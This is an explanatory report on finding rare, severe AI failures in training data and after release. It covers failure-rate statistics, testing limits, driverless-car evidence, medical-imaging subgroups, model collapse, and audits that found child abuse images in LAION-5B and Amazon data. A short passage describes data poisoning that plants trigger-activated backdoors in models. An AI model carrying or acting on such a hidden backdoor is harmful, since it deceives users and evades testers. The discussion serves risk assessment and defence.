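# Identifying rare, severe risks in AI training data and over an AI system's lifetime

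## What counts as a rare, severe AI failure and where it can start

A rare, severe AI failure is one that is unlikely in any single use but has grave consequences when it occurs. For example, a system that serves almost everyone well can still, very occasionally, recommend a lethal dose of a medicine. Developers train a model on a very large number of examples, adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs fit them, and then release it to people who will ask it things that nobody tried beforehand.

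Before release, developers and outside auditors can look for causes of these failures in the training data. After release, they have to keep looking because the model, its users and the tools around it continue to change.

### Probability, exposure and severity

The EU's AI Act (European Commission, *Article 3*) defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. *The Risks of Machine Learning Systems* (Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter, 2022) uses an almost identical definition from the standards body ISO. Neither definition specifies how to combine the two parts, and neither includes the number of times people use the system. The paper does list scale as a separate risk factor, because a system that affects a community of 42 people can do less damage than the same system used worldwide.

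A first calculation of expected harm uses three quantities. The probability per use, p, is the chance that one use of the system produces the failure. Exposure, N, is the number of uses in which the failure could occur over a stated period, such as a day. Severity, S, is the harm that one failure causes, in a suitable unit such as deaths or dollars. The expected harm over the period is their product, p × N × S.

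If a failure has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring each time a system is used, and people use the system a million times a day, the expected number of failures is one a day. Some days will have none and some will have several. The chance that all million uses avoid the failure is 0.999999^1,000,000, or about 0.37, so the chance of at least one failure on a given day is about 63%. Over a week, it is 99.9%.

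A million uses a day is small by current standards. By mid-2025, people were sending ChatGPT about 2.5 billion messages a day, according to the United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. If each message counts as one use, a one-in-a-million failure would happen about 2,500 times a day at that volume, and a one-in-a-billion failure two or three times. The same page reports more than 700 million weekly users for mid-2025, and OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion for September 2026, so daily use is probably higher now.

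The 63% figure assumes that every use carries the same risk. Real queries differ. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, define the elicitation probability of a query as the probability that this one fixed query, sampled repeatedly, produces a given behaviour. (Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same question can get a refusal nine hundred times and a dangerous answer once.) If the queries on some day have elicitation probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, the chance of at least one failure is

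1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

With every p equal to one in a million and n equal to a million, this gives the 63% again.

The formula also assumes that outputs are independent. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, makes the same assumption and calls it a practical approximation, because outputs from one deployed service may share a cause, such as a temporary server fault. Users can also create dependence. If one odd prompt makes a system fail every time, and people who find it reuse or share it, the failures will cluster. The long-run average may still be one a day, but more days will have none, a few will have dozens, and the chance of at least one failure on a given day will be below 63%. The days with dozens may matter more than the average to anyone planning a response.

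### Why average accuracy hides the risk

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right, so it counts every wrong answer equally. Suppose two systems answer questions about medicine doses. System A is wrong 2% of the time, and all its errors are mild, with a severity of 1 unit each. System B makes mild errors only 1% of the time, but one answer in a million is lethal, with a severity of 1,000,000 units.

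| | Accuracy | Harm per use, mild errors | Harm per use, lethal errors | Expected harm per use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 98% | 0.02 | 0 | 0.02 |
| System B | 99% | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.01 |

System B is more accurate but does about fifty times as much harm. A test is unlikely to reveal this. Jones and colleagues put typical evaluation sets at hundreds to thousands of queries, and the chance of seeing the lethal answer even once in 1,000 queries is about 0.1%. The lethal answers lie in the tail of the probability distribution, the extreme part that is rarely reached, so they barely change an average.

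The comparison depends on the severity figure. If it were 10,000 units instead of 1,000,000, the two systems would have equal expected harm. Somebody has to choose that number, and for the gravest harms there may be little past experience to base it on. Another weakness of expected harm is that it treats one failure of severity 1,000,000 as equal to a million failures of severity 1, even though a society can absorb and correct a million small errors in a way that it cannot absorb one catastrophe. For high-stakes risks, where a single failure could be catastrophic, Jones and colleagues therefore ask for the probability of at least one failure.

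Some experimental evidence suggests that ordinary scores miss differences in reliability. Broadwater took about 90 safety prompts based on AIR-BENCH 2024, a public benchmark, and first scored several models in roughly the usual way, with three answers per prompt and the randomness setting at zero. He then sampled the same prompts many more times, at that setting and at two higher ones. Models with similar scores in the first test could have substantially different failure rates under repeated sampling. However, he counted gibberish as well as harmful answers as failures, so the result shows how often models misbehave at all and bears only indirectly on grave and very rare cases.

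Accuracy can also mislead even when the sample is large. Developers commonly measure it on held-out data, which are examples they set aside from the same collection they trained on. Tan and colleagues point out that this assumes the world after release looks like the training data. Any dangerous situation missing from that collection will also be missing from the held-out data.

### From data collection to everyday use

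The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, divides the development of a general-purpose AI system into six stages: data collection and curation, pretraining, post-training, system integration, release, and monitoring and updates after release. The stages overlap, and different companies sometimes handle different stages, so the people who run a system may never have seen its training data.

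Developers and data workers begin by gathering and cleaning examples, which for the largest models come from across the internet. A failure can start here if the data lacks a case the system later encounters. Tan and his co-authors describe a self-driving car trained on data from Sweden. The data contains no jumping kangaroos, so the car may fail to recognise and avoid one in Australia. Cleaning can also create gaps. A filter that drops every text containing a blocklisted word may remove harmless writing in minority dialects, so the model learns less about how those speakers express themselves.

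Someone may also deliberately place material in training data to change what a model does, which is called data poisoning. It can install a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase. An ordinary test without the trigger would not show it. Provenance is the record of where data came from, who made it and how it was changed. Without that record, an auditor has only the content to examine, so both gaps and planted material are harder to find.

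Pretraining is the first and largest training stage. The developer trains the model on billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Few developers can afford this, and many others build on a finished pretrained model, so they have little control over its data and inherit whatever is in it. Some of these models were trained on private datasets that outside researchers cannot audit. Models can also memorise personal information during training, and an attacker may later be able to extract it. This failure could be very rare per use but serious for the person concerned.

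Post-training covers the later stages that turn a pretrained model into an assistant or agent. In fine-tuning, developers train the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In reinforcement learning, they reward wanted outputs and penalise unwanted ones. Because people choose this data with some care, its dangers are often less visible. Examples that look harmless one by one can teach something that nobody intended. The automated essay grader for the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, shows this general problem in an older and simpler system. Marked essays don't look dangerous, yet the grader favoured long words and long essays over relevant content, and so gave memorised text too much credit. Post-training also relies increasingly on synthetic data, which other models generate, and the provenance of that data has to include the model that made it.

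During system integration, developers connect the model to other components, such as filters, web search or software that lets it carry out tasks. The model's errors may then become more severe, even if its error rate stays the same. A wrong command in a chat window has no effect until a person runs it, but an agent, a system that acts with little human oversight, may run it immediately. The *International AI Safety Report* says that with agents in general, people have less opportunity to step in before a failure does harm.

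A developer might test a system on thousands or even millions of inputs, but after release it may receive billions (*Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, 2026). The developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download, cannot recall it if someone later discovers a failure. The developer also cannot easily count how often the model is used, since people can run it outside any monitored environment, so N, the number of uses in the calculation, is a guess.

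Use keeps changing after that. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) followed a 0.1% sample of users with accounts created since October 2025. Six months after signing up, they sent 50% more messages a day than at the start and had tried twice as many distinct tasks. More than half of active users now write mainly in a language other than English. If the probability of failure per message stayed fixed, 50% more messages would mean 50% more expected failures from those users. But the probability can rise, because a new task or language can bring inputs on which the model is less reliable. Drift is a change over time in the inputs a deployed system receives, or in the right outputs for them. Developers also change the system itself, so a risk estimate made before such a change describes a somewhat different system. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI announced more plugins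 for ChatGPT, along with agents that take on ongoing responsibilities.

### Unknown rates and unknown kinds

A developer can know that a failure is possible without knowing how often it happens. Jones and colleagues use the example of a model that explains how to make chlorine gas. Once the behaviour is defined, a grader (a model or person that labels whether an output shows the behaviour) can check outputs for it, but the developer still needs to estimate how often it occurs, which may be hard. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that an estimate that is too low can hide a real failure, while one that is too high causes false alarms and wastes auditors' time. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that methods that search for extreme failures can show where and how a model fails without showing how likely ordinary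 use is to trigger the failure.

If nobody has thought of a kind of failure, there is no definition to give a grader. Failures of that kind can't be counted, and the formula for the chance of at least one failure can't be used. More test queries help only if someone reading the outputs happens to notice something strange.

Many real cases fall in between. The engineers of the Swedish car know that cars can crash and can measure how often theirs does, but they did not foresee the kangaroo. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* explains that a forecast from an evaluation set tends to be too low when deployment contains a rare kind of input that the set lacks. A larger sample from Swedish roads would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be wrong for Australia.

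### Two skills in the US Defense Department's framework

The US Defense Department treats finding such risks in data and following risk over time as separate skills. Both appear in its cyber workforce framework, a catalogue of jobs in building, running and defending American cyber resources. The framework has 74 work roles, each with a list of tasks, knowledge, skills and abilities, according to *Cyber Workforce FRAMEWORK*, a page from the department's chief information officer.

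The Department of Defense's public site, DoD Cyber Exchange, defines Skill 7067 as "identifying low-probability, high-impact risks in machine learning training data sets" and Skill 7069 as "identifying risk over the lifespan of an AI solution". Both are core skills for the AI Risk & Ethics Specialist, who assesses technical and societal risks, and for the AI Test & Evaluation Specialist. For the AI/ML Specialist, who builds the models, the site's *AI/ML Specialist* page lists 7067 as core but 7069 only as additional. This is a little odd, since the role's definition includes modifying AI applications as well as designing them. Conference slides from AFCEA (2026), a defence and communications association, still listed all three roles in April 2026.

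The entries for the two skills are one line each and give no method or threshold for what counts as low probability. The framework is more specific about when to reassess risk. DoD Cyber Exchange's *AI Risk & Ethics Specialist* page lists task 5905 as an additional task for that role, which is to assess risk whenever a system undergoes a major change, someone detects emergent behaviour, or someone reports unintended consequences. Each of these is a reassessment condition, meaning an event, threshold or date that obliges a developer to assess risk again.

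## What a clean test record proves about rare failures

A developer who tests a system 300,000 times and sees no failure has learned something about its failure rate, but less than they might expect from so many tests. The failure could be impossible, or just rare enough for the tests to have missed it. A short calculation gives the highest failure rate that still fits the result.

### The rule of three

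If each test fails with probability p, and the tests are independent, the chance that all n of them pass is (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the less likely a clean run becomes. By convention, statisticians look for the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so n × p ≈ 3 and

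p ≈ 3/n.

If n tests produce no failures, the probability of failure per test, p, is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 95% means that if p were any higher, n tests would all pass less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that p has a 95% probability of being below 3/n, because that also depends on what one believed before the tests. For 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n.

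A system that passes 300,000 tests without a failure could still fail about once in every 100,000 uses. If people use it ten million times a day, that rate would mean about 100 failures a day. The true number may well be zero, but we can't tell which from these tests alone.

| Clean tests | Highest failure rate still allowed | Failures a day at ten million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 30,000 |
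| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 100 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 |
| 3 billion | 1 in 1 billion | 0.01 |

To bring the upper limit down to one expected failure a day, a developer needs clean tests equal to about three days of use. ChatGPT handled 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, so it would need about 7.5 billion tests. The same arithmetic applies to training data. If an auditor reads 3,000 randomly chosen documents from a training set and finds nothing wrong, one document in 1,000 could still be harmful.

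### What the tests add to earlier beliefs

A Bayesian calculation starts from a prior, which is a probability distribution describing what someone believes about p before testing, and updates it with the results. The simplest choice is a uniform prior, which treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After n clean tests, the updated distribution is proportional to (1 − p)^n. Averaging over it, the chance that the next m tests are also clean is

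(n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

If m equals n, this is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), or just over one half. After 300,000 clean tests, the next 300,000 have about an even chance of all being clean. The chance of a day of ten million uses without a failure is only about 3%.

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) derives the same result for running time instead of separate tests. If a program has run for some time without failing, and the observer knows nothing else about it, it has a 50:50 chance of running for the same length of time again without failing. An observer who wants even odds of a billion hours without failure must first see the program run for a billion hours without failing.

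But a uniform prior is very pessimistic. It gives a 50% chance that the system fails more than half the time, which nobody would believe of a product close to release. Littlewood and Strigini concede that the prior they use to represent ignorance is "rather unrealistic", so they asked instead what someone would have to believe before testing to conclude, after 1,000 clean hours, that a program had even odds of lasting a million hours. In one of their solutions, the person must already give it a 46% chance of lasting that long, and the 1,000 hours of testing only raise this to 50%.

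### Why testing alone cannot show very high reliability

Engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. In civil aviation, the target for critical systems is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, according to Littlewood and Strigini.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how long it would take to check a requirement of this kind. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight has a mean time to failure of about 10 billion hours. A tester running one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see a failure. With 10,000 copies, the average wait would be 114 years, and one failure is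 too few for a reliable estimate of the failure rate.

Fixing bugs during testing helps, but with diminishing returns, because frequent bugs show up early and the rest take longer to find. Littlewood and Strigini give data from a command and control system in which, between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew almost twelvefold while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. In some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to the bugs found in one experimental program and calculated that, if the trend continued, finding the last bug that had to be fixed to meet the aviation target would take about 340,000 years.

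Developers can also have several teams write the same program separately and let the versions vote. If two versions each fail independently once in 100,000 hours, they should almost never fail together. But independence is hard to establish. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson with 27 versions of one program and a million inputs, in which versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason is that some inputs are harder than others, so an input that makes one version fail is more likely to make another fail. The same concern applies when a developer uses one language model to check another. If the first gives a dangerous answer once in a million uses and the second misses one dangerous answer in 1,000, a dangerous answer should get through once in a billion uses, but only if the inputs that cause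 the first model's dangerous answers don't also make the second more likely to miss them.

A good track record doesn't help much either. Suppose a company's development method has produced a sufficiently reliable product five times out of five. With no other information, the formula above gives a one-in-seven chance that the sixth product won't be reliable enough. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that combining several such sources of evidence raises confidence somewhat, but nowhere near enough for the aviation target. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* explains that IEC 61508, a safety standard for electronic systems, recommends statistical testing for its most critical software while recognising that this can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

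### How far driverless cars have got

Self-driving cars are the best-documented attempt to gather enough evidence through use. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how many miles that would take. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States. By the rule of three, a driverless fleet needs to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that its fatality rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

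If some deaths do occur, the fleet needs many more miles. More common outcomes need far fewer:

| Miles needed to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than human drivers', if none occur | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% better than human drivers' | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

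When Kalra and Paddock were writing, Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles. Its successor, Waymo, had driven just over 220 million miles without a human driver by the end of March 2026, according to Waymo (2026), and 271.3 million by the end of June. At that pace, it would have passed 275 million in July.

This is enough to settle the question for injuries, at least on the roads where the cars drove. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It also reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death, about 3 instead of 58. Chance can't plausibly explain a gap that large. These are the company's own comparisons, but an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found that Waymo crashed less often than human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less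 often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million miles. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that the study found one exception, Austin, where Waymo's rate was higher than that of human drivers.

The evidence on deaths is much weaker. Driving 275 million miles shows with 95% confidence that a fleet's death rate is below the 2013 national rate only if nobody has died, and Waymo's most severe category combines deaths with serious injuries. At the national rate, we would expect about three deaths in 271 million miles. If a fleet had none over that distance, we could be about 95% confident that its death rate is lower, and a single death would reduce that to about 79%. The national rate also includes freeways, while Waymo's comparison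 uses human crash rates on surface streets only.

Waymo's excellent record on city streets did not predict its driverless cars' problems on freeways. On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the cars from freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that three of the cars had entered an active construction closure six days earlier, and that another had tried to get around police cars that were slowing traffic. Similar incidents in May had already led to restrictions and corrective actions. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the regulator concluded the cars were still a hazard because of "recurring incursions" into construction zones.

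### Four assumptions, applied to AI systems

The calculations so far assume that tests resemble real use, that trials are independent, that the system doesn't change, and that somebody notices every failure. All four assumptions are doubtful for AI systems, and some can throw the results off by a large factor.

Suppose one in every 100,000 questions to an assistant always makes it fail, such as a question about a certain medicine in a language its developer never tried. In 300,000 tests drawn at random from real use, about three such questions would appear, giving the developer a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. If the developer instead writes the 300,000 questions without thinking of that language, the tests will never reveal this failure. As with the car trained in Sweden, more data of the same sort would not help. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to predict a program's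 reliability in one environment from tests in another. The risk from backdoors is even harder to estimate, because an attacker who knows the trigger can use it as often as they like, however rare it was in past use.

A lack of independence between tests is less obvious. A developer might run 300,000 tests by sampling 300 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. This tests those prompts thoroughly but covers no others. If some prompts always cause a failure and all others never do, the 299 extra answers per prompt add nothing, and the rule of three has to use n = 1,000. The upper limit on the failure rate is then 3 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 100,000, or 30,000 failures a day instead of 100. Real prompts usually fall between this extreme and full independence, so the right n is somewhere between 1,000 and 300,000, but the number of tests alone isn't enough to determine it.

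Deployed systems also change. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's constant changes to its software and vehicles make it hard to draw firm conclusions from miles that earlier versions drove. Language models have the same problem whenever a developer updates them, and their inputs can drift even when the model stays fixed. Strictly speaking, the count of clean tests resets to zero after each update. That seems too strict for a small change, since most of what the old tests showed probably still holds. But Littlewood and Strigini point out that even a bug fix can introduce a new fault, with no upper limit on how much worse it makes the program. There is also no accepted measure of how similar two versions are, so nobody can say what fraction of the old tests should still count.

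Finally, a test record includes only the failures that someone recognises. If a grader catches a fraction d of the failures, n apparently clean tests limit p to about 3/(n × d). A grader that catches half of them doubles the limit, from 100 failures a day to 200 in the running example. The developer can make this correction if d is known. But for a subtle failure, such as a plausible but wrong dose, d may be close to zero, and the developer will have few confirmed examples from which to measure it. The record also depends on what people choose to count. Waymo's cars hit nobody in the construction closure, so those drives would count as clean in crash statistics.

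### Getting more from a limited number of tests

The most direct way to improve on the rule of three is to test where failures are likely. Suppose that lethal answers come only from questions about medicine doses, and that these make up one in 10,000 uses. If 300,000 tests on dose questions are clean, the failure rate on those questions is below one in 100,000, so the rate over all uses is below one in a billion. Ordinary testing would need 3 billion clean tests to show the same. Importance sampling and extreme value methods are more refined ways to use rare but dangerous cases.

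The saving depends on the developer knowing which questions can produce a lethal answer. If a question about mixing garden chemicals can also produce one, the one-in-a-billion figure is wrong, and asking more dose questions won't correct it. Engineers can test a bridge with loads well beyond normal traffic because they understand how strain increases with weight. Littlewood and Strigini argue that software generally lacks a comparable scale of stress, because its failures come from particular combinations of events that are hard to foresee. They therefore regard "stress testing" mainly as a way to find bugs, not to measure reliability.

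Simulation makes testing faster, which for language models is a serious answer to the older pessimism about testing for rare failures. Butler and Finelli were concerned with flight controls that process ten or more inputs a second, so even a short flight has a huge number of chances to fail. They calculated that if a system received only one input a day, and a tester could run each input in a tenth of a second, the test would take 1.3 years instead of more than a million years. They thought few real-time systems would be that easy to test. A chatbot is much closer to the easy case because its developer can run many copies at once. If an answer takes ten seconds and 10,000 copies run in parallel, 3 billion answers take about 35 days.

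In their retrospective *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agree that faster computers had made very long tests feasible. They say they never proposed a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, though others often cite them for one. But they argue that as tests get longer, doubts about the simulated environment and how results are judged become more important than the number of tests. For a chatbot, someone has to supply 3 billion realistic and sufficiently different conversations. A grader that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000 would produce 3 million false alarms, which people would have to check before calling the record clean.

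Another approach is to add evidence from outside the tests. Conservative Bayesian inference does this without requiring a complete prior. The developer states only a part of it that they can defend, for example "we are 90% confident that this failure is so rare that our tests would never show it". The method then assumes the worst about the rest. To support a claim that the failure rate is below p, the worst case puts the remaining 10% of belief just above p, where the claim is false but a clean record is still fairly likely. If c is the initial confidence, the confidence after n clean tests is at least

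c / (c + (1 − c)(1 − p)^n).

For a claimed limit of one in a million, the results are:

| Confidence before testing | After 300,000 clean tests | After 3 million clean tests |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 57% | 95% |
| 90% | 92% | 99.4% |

Passing 300,000 tests barely changes either probability. Passing three million changes both substantially, but a developer who starts at 90% still ends with about a tenth as much doubt as one who starts at 50%. The developer therefore has to justify the 90%. Littlewood and Strigini insist that a strong prior needs a scientific basis, and it isn't clear what that would be for a large language model. Data audits and experience with earlier models can contribute, but there is no agreed way to convert either into a probability.

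*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a system-safety mailing list, describes related work on the problem that Kalra and Paddock posed. The writer's group asked how much driving adds to the confidence a company could justify beforehand, reasoning that nobody would develop a car without first taking precautions. They found this more realistic than considering only mileage, but strong claims were still hard to prove. Waymo also keeps prior arguments separate from driving results. It uses a safety case, a structured argument made beforehand, to decide whether a software version is safe enough to release, and treats its crash statistics as a check afterwards.

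A designer can also avoid needing such extreme reliability from one component. At the time of Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper, British nuclear guidelines did not allow anyone to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. Separate safety mechanisms had to provide the rest of the protection. By the rule of three, supporting a claim of one failure in 10,000 demands takes only about 30,000 clean tests.

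## Audits of real training data: missing cases, illegal material and unknown origins

Auditors can find the causes of some failures in the training data, including failures that no tester would think to look for. Like testers, they may have to find a handful of important items among billions. Auditors of real datasets have found too few examples of some dangerous cases, illegal images that developers didn't know they had, and that developers often can't say where their data came from.

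### Dangerous cases under a broad label

A medical dataset can include a disease but have few examples of its most dangerous form. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) studied this in models that read X-rays. Such a model might learn from images labelled "pneumothorax" (a collapsed lung). Some of these patients already have a chest drain, a tube inserted as treatment, and are usually out of danger. Others are untreated and could die, but their images have the same label. The paper uses the term "hidden stratification" for a class that contains distinct groups the labels don't separate. A model can do badly on one of these groups without anyone noticing.

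The team examined a model trained on CXR14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewed its mistakes and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no chest drain, then sorted every collapsed lung in the test set by whether it had one. The team scored the model by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that it ranks a random X-ray with the condition above a random X-ray without it, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The model scored 0.87 overall, 0.94 on cases with a drain and 0.77 on cases without one. Because 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain, the overall score mostly reflected patients whom doctors had already diagnosed and treated.

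A second model, which looked for hip fractures, missed about 12 of 643 (about 2%). The misses included about four of the 38 fractures that the radiologist had classed as subtle (roughly 10%). With so few subtle fractures, the true miss rate for them could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 25%. Neither group is very rare, and a test set of this size would most likely contain no examples of a one-in-a-million group.

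Reading a model's mistakes works only if the reader spots the pattern. Doctors can instead list the subtypes in advance and label the test data for them, but they will leave out any they didn't think of. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried an automatic method, which groups images that the model represents in similar ways and compares the groups' error rates. It did fairly well on the collapsed lungs, where 17% of the images in the high-error group had a drain, against 84% in the low-error group. It failed to separate the known subtypes in a set of bone X-rays.

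*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) suggests one reason such methods can fail. Training teaches a network to ignore irrelevant differences between images, such as how a machine took them. If one of those differences causes errors, the network's representation may not reveal it. Patient records don't always help either. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that the details available to developers aren't always the ones that matter clinically.

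### How rare cases vanish when models learn from models

Training on the output of other models can make rare cases even rarer. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when each model is trained on text generated by the previous one. They found that the resulting decline, which they call model collapse, begins in the tails of the distribution, where the rare cases are.

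The simplest cause is chance. If a case makes up one in a million of the items a model produces, a generated dataset of a million items has about a 37% chance of missing it. A model trained only on a dataset without the case can't learn it, so the case is lost permanently. If the case survives, it faces a similar risk in the next round. Even if every model copied the frequencies in its data perfectly, the chance that the case has disappeared by the fifth round would be about 73%. A case that makes up one item in 1,000 would start with about a thousand examples and almost certainly survive all five rounds.

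Shumailov and colleagues tested the process on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia text, used it to generate a new dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that dataset, and repeated this for nine generations. The later models were worse at predicting the original text. When the team kept a random 10% of the original data in every round, performance dropped only slightly.

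Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that new data on the web doesn't usually replace old data. They trained successive generations of small language models on children's stories. The error rose with every round when each generation's output replaced the earlier stories, but it stayed level or fell when they added the output to the earlier stories. They also proved that, for a simple linear model, adding data in this way keeps the error below a fixed limit, however many rounds there are.

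This answers the fear that models will become useless, but average error can stay low while rare cases disappear. One of their own experiments suggests this. Models trained on an accumulating set of face images still varied major features such as gender, but no longer seemed to produce glasses and accessories.

*Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) measured the loss of rare words. With no fresh human text, the share of rare words that survived fell to 4% of its starting value by the sixth generation. With 30% fresh text, the decline stopped within two generations, but the share had already fallen to about 41%. The model spelled words out letter by letter and got most rare ones wrong in the first generation, so a modern system would probably lose fewer. A pretrained model in the same study still had 59% after ten generations of training on only its own output, presumably because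 it had learned rare words earlier.

Theorists haven't settled how much real data is needed to prevent model collapse. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulating data prevents collapse under standard statistical assumptions, even as the share of real data shrinks towards zero, but it also constructs artificial cases where collapse happens arbitrarily fast. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites earlier work in which mixing real and synthetic data did not prevent it. Some of the disagreement is about terminology. *Position* (2025) shows that researchers use "model collapse" to mean several different things, only one of which is losing the tails of the data distribution.

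*AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026) analysed more than 800,000 synthetic medical items, including clinical notes and images. Without human checking, rare but critical findings, including pneumothorax, vanished from the generated data. The models' confidence hid the decline. An auditor could look for such losses by counting known findings in a dataset, but would need to know which records a model had written.

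### Child abuse images in LAION-5B

An auditor can search for harmful material much faster if somebody has already catalogued it. Child protection organisations keep databases of known abuse images. In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023) used these databases to search LAION-5B, a public dataset of about 5.8 billion web links to images, with captions, from the non-profit LAION. Developers used parts of it to train Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator.

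The databases hold hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from files. A cryptographic hash changes completely if anyone alters the file at all. A perceptual hash stays similar after small changes, such as resizing, so it can also match altered copies.

Thiel couldn't check all 5.8 billion images. His main tool, Microsoft's PhotoDNA, accepted only about five requests a second, he told Hendrix (2023) in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*. At that rate, the full check would have taken about 37 years. So he started with images that LAION's own software had rated most likely to be unsafe. PhotoDNA compared them with known abuse material, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection checked the matches. Searching for images similar in theme to the confirmed ones then gave him hundreds of thousands more candidates. A classifier from Thorn, a child-safety organisation, helped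 find images that weren't in any database. He also compared the dataset's stored hashes with a list from the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). The researchers never viewed the images, according to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*.

404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed* reports that the search produced 3,226 suspected images, of which outside organisations confirmed 1,008. The true number was probably higher, because about 30% of the links that the team checked were already dead, and people who downloaded the dataset earlier may have received the images behind them. Thiel told Hendrix his gut feeling was that the real figure was two to five times what he had found. LAION (2024) later compared the dataset with 16.2 million hashes and found 2,236 matching links, including the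 1,008. It calls 2,236 an upper bound, but that total covers only images its partner organisations already knew about, since a new image has no hash in their databases.

LAION took the dataset offline on December 19, 2023, after learning of the findings from journalists. If it had removed only the links to abuse images, anyone could have found those links by comparing the old and new versions. LAION therefore removed about 65 million entries in all, to hide the illegal links in a much larger list. It released the new version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024.

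Cleaning a dataset doesn't change the models already trained on it. Thiel estimated that people had built thousands of models on Stable Diffusion 1.5 alone. PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024) reports that the company Runway removed version 1.5 from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets, but it couldn't recall copies that people had already downloaded.

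It is less clear how much these images changed the models. According to the Stanford report, the images probably had some effect, but it may not have been drastic, because a model can produce abuse images by combining the concepts of children and sexual activity. Measuring the effect would require comparing a model trained on the images with one trained without them.

### Amazon's million reports

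Amazon found far more suspected material in its own data but could tell investigators much less about it. NCMEC received 1.5 million reports connected with generative AI in 2025, including 1.1 million from Amazon's AI services, according to its report *The Work Never Stops* (2026). All other organisations together sent just over 12,000 reports of abuse material in AI training data.

Amazon used software to compare files with hashes of known abuse images and removed the matches before training, according to a Bloomberg investigation carried in The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026). The screening may have worked well at keeping illegal images out of its models. In January 2026, Amazon said it knew of no case in which its models had generated such material.

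The reports were useless to investigators. Amazon said it had obtained the data from outside sources and had no details of its origin, so NCMEC couldn't find out where an image was online or ask anyone to take it down, and the police couldn't look for the person who had shared it. In an update to her *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, Pfefferkorn relays NCMEC's complaint that the reports didn't even include the file or its hash. Amazon told Engadget (*Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*) that it had warned NCMEC of this when it set up the reporting channel in 2024. Other companies sent far fewer reports but usually said more about the source.

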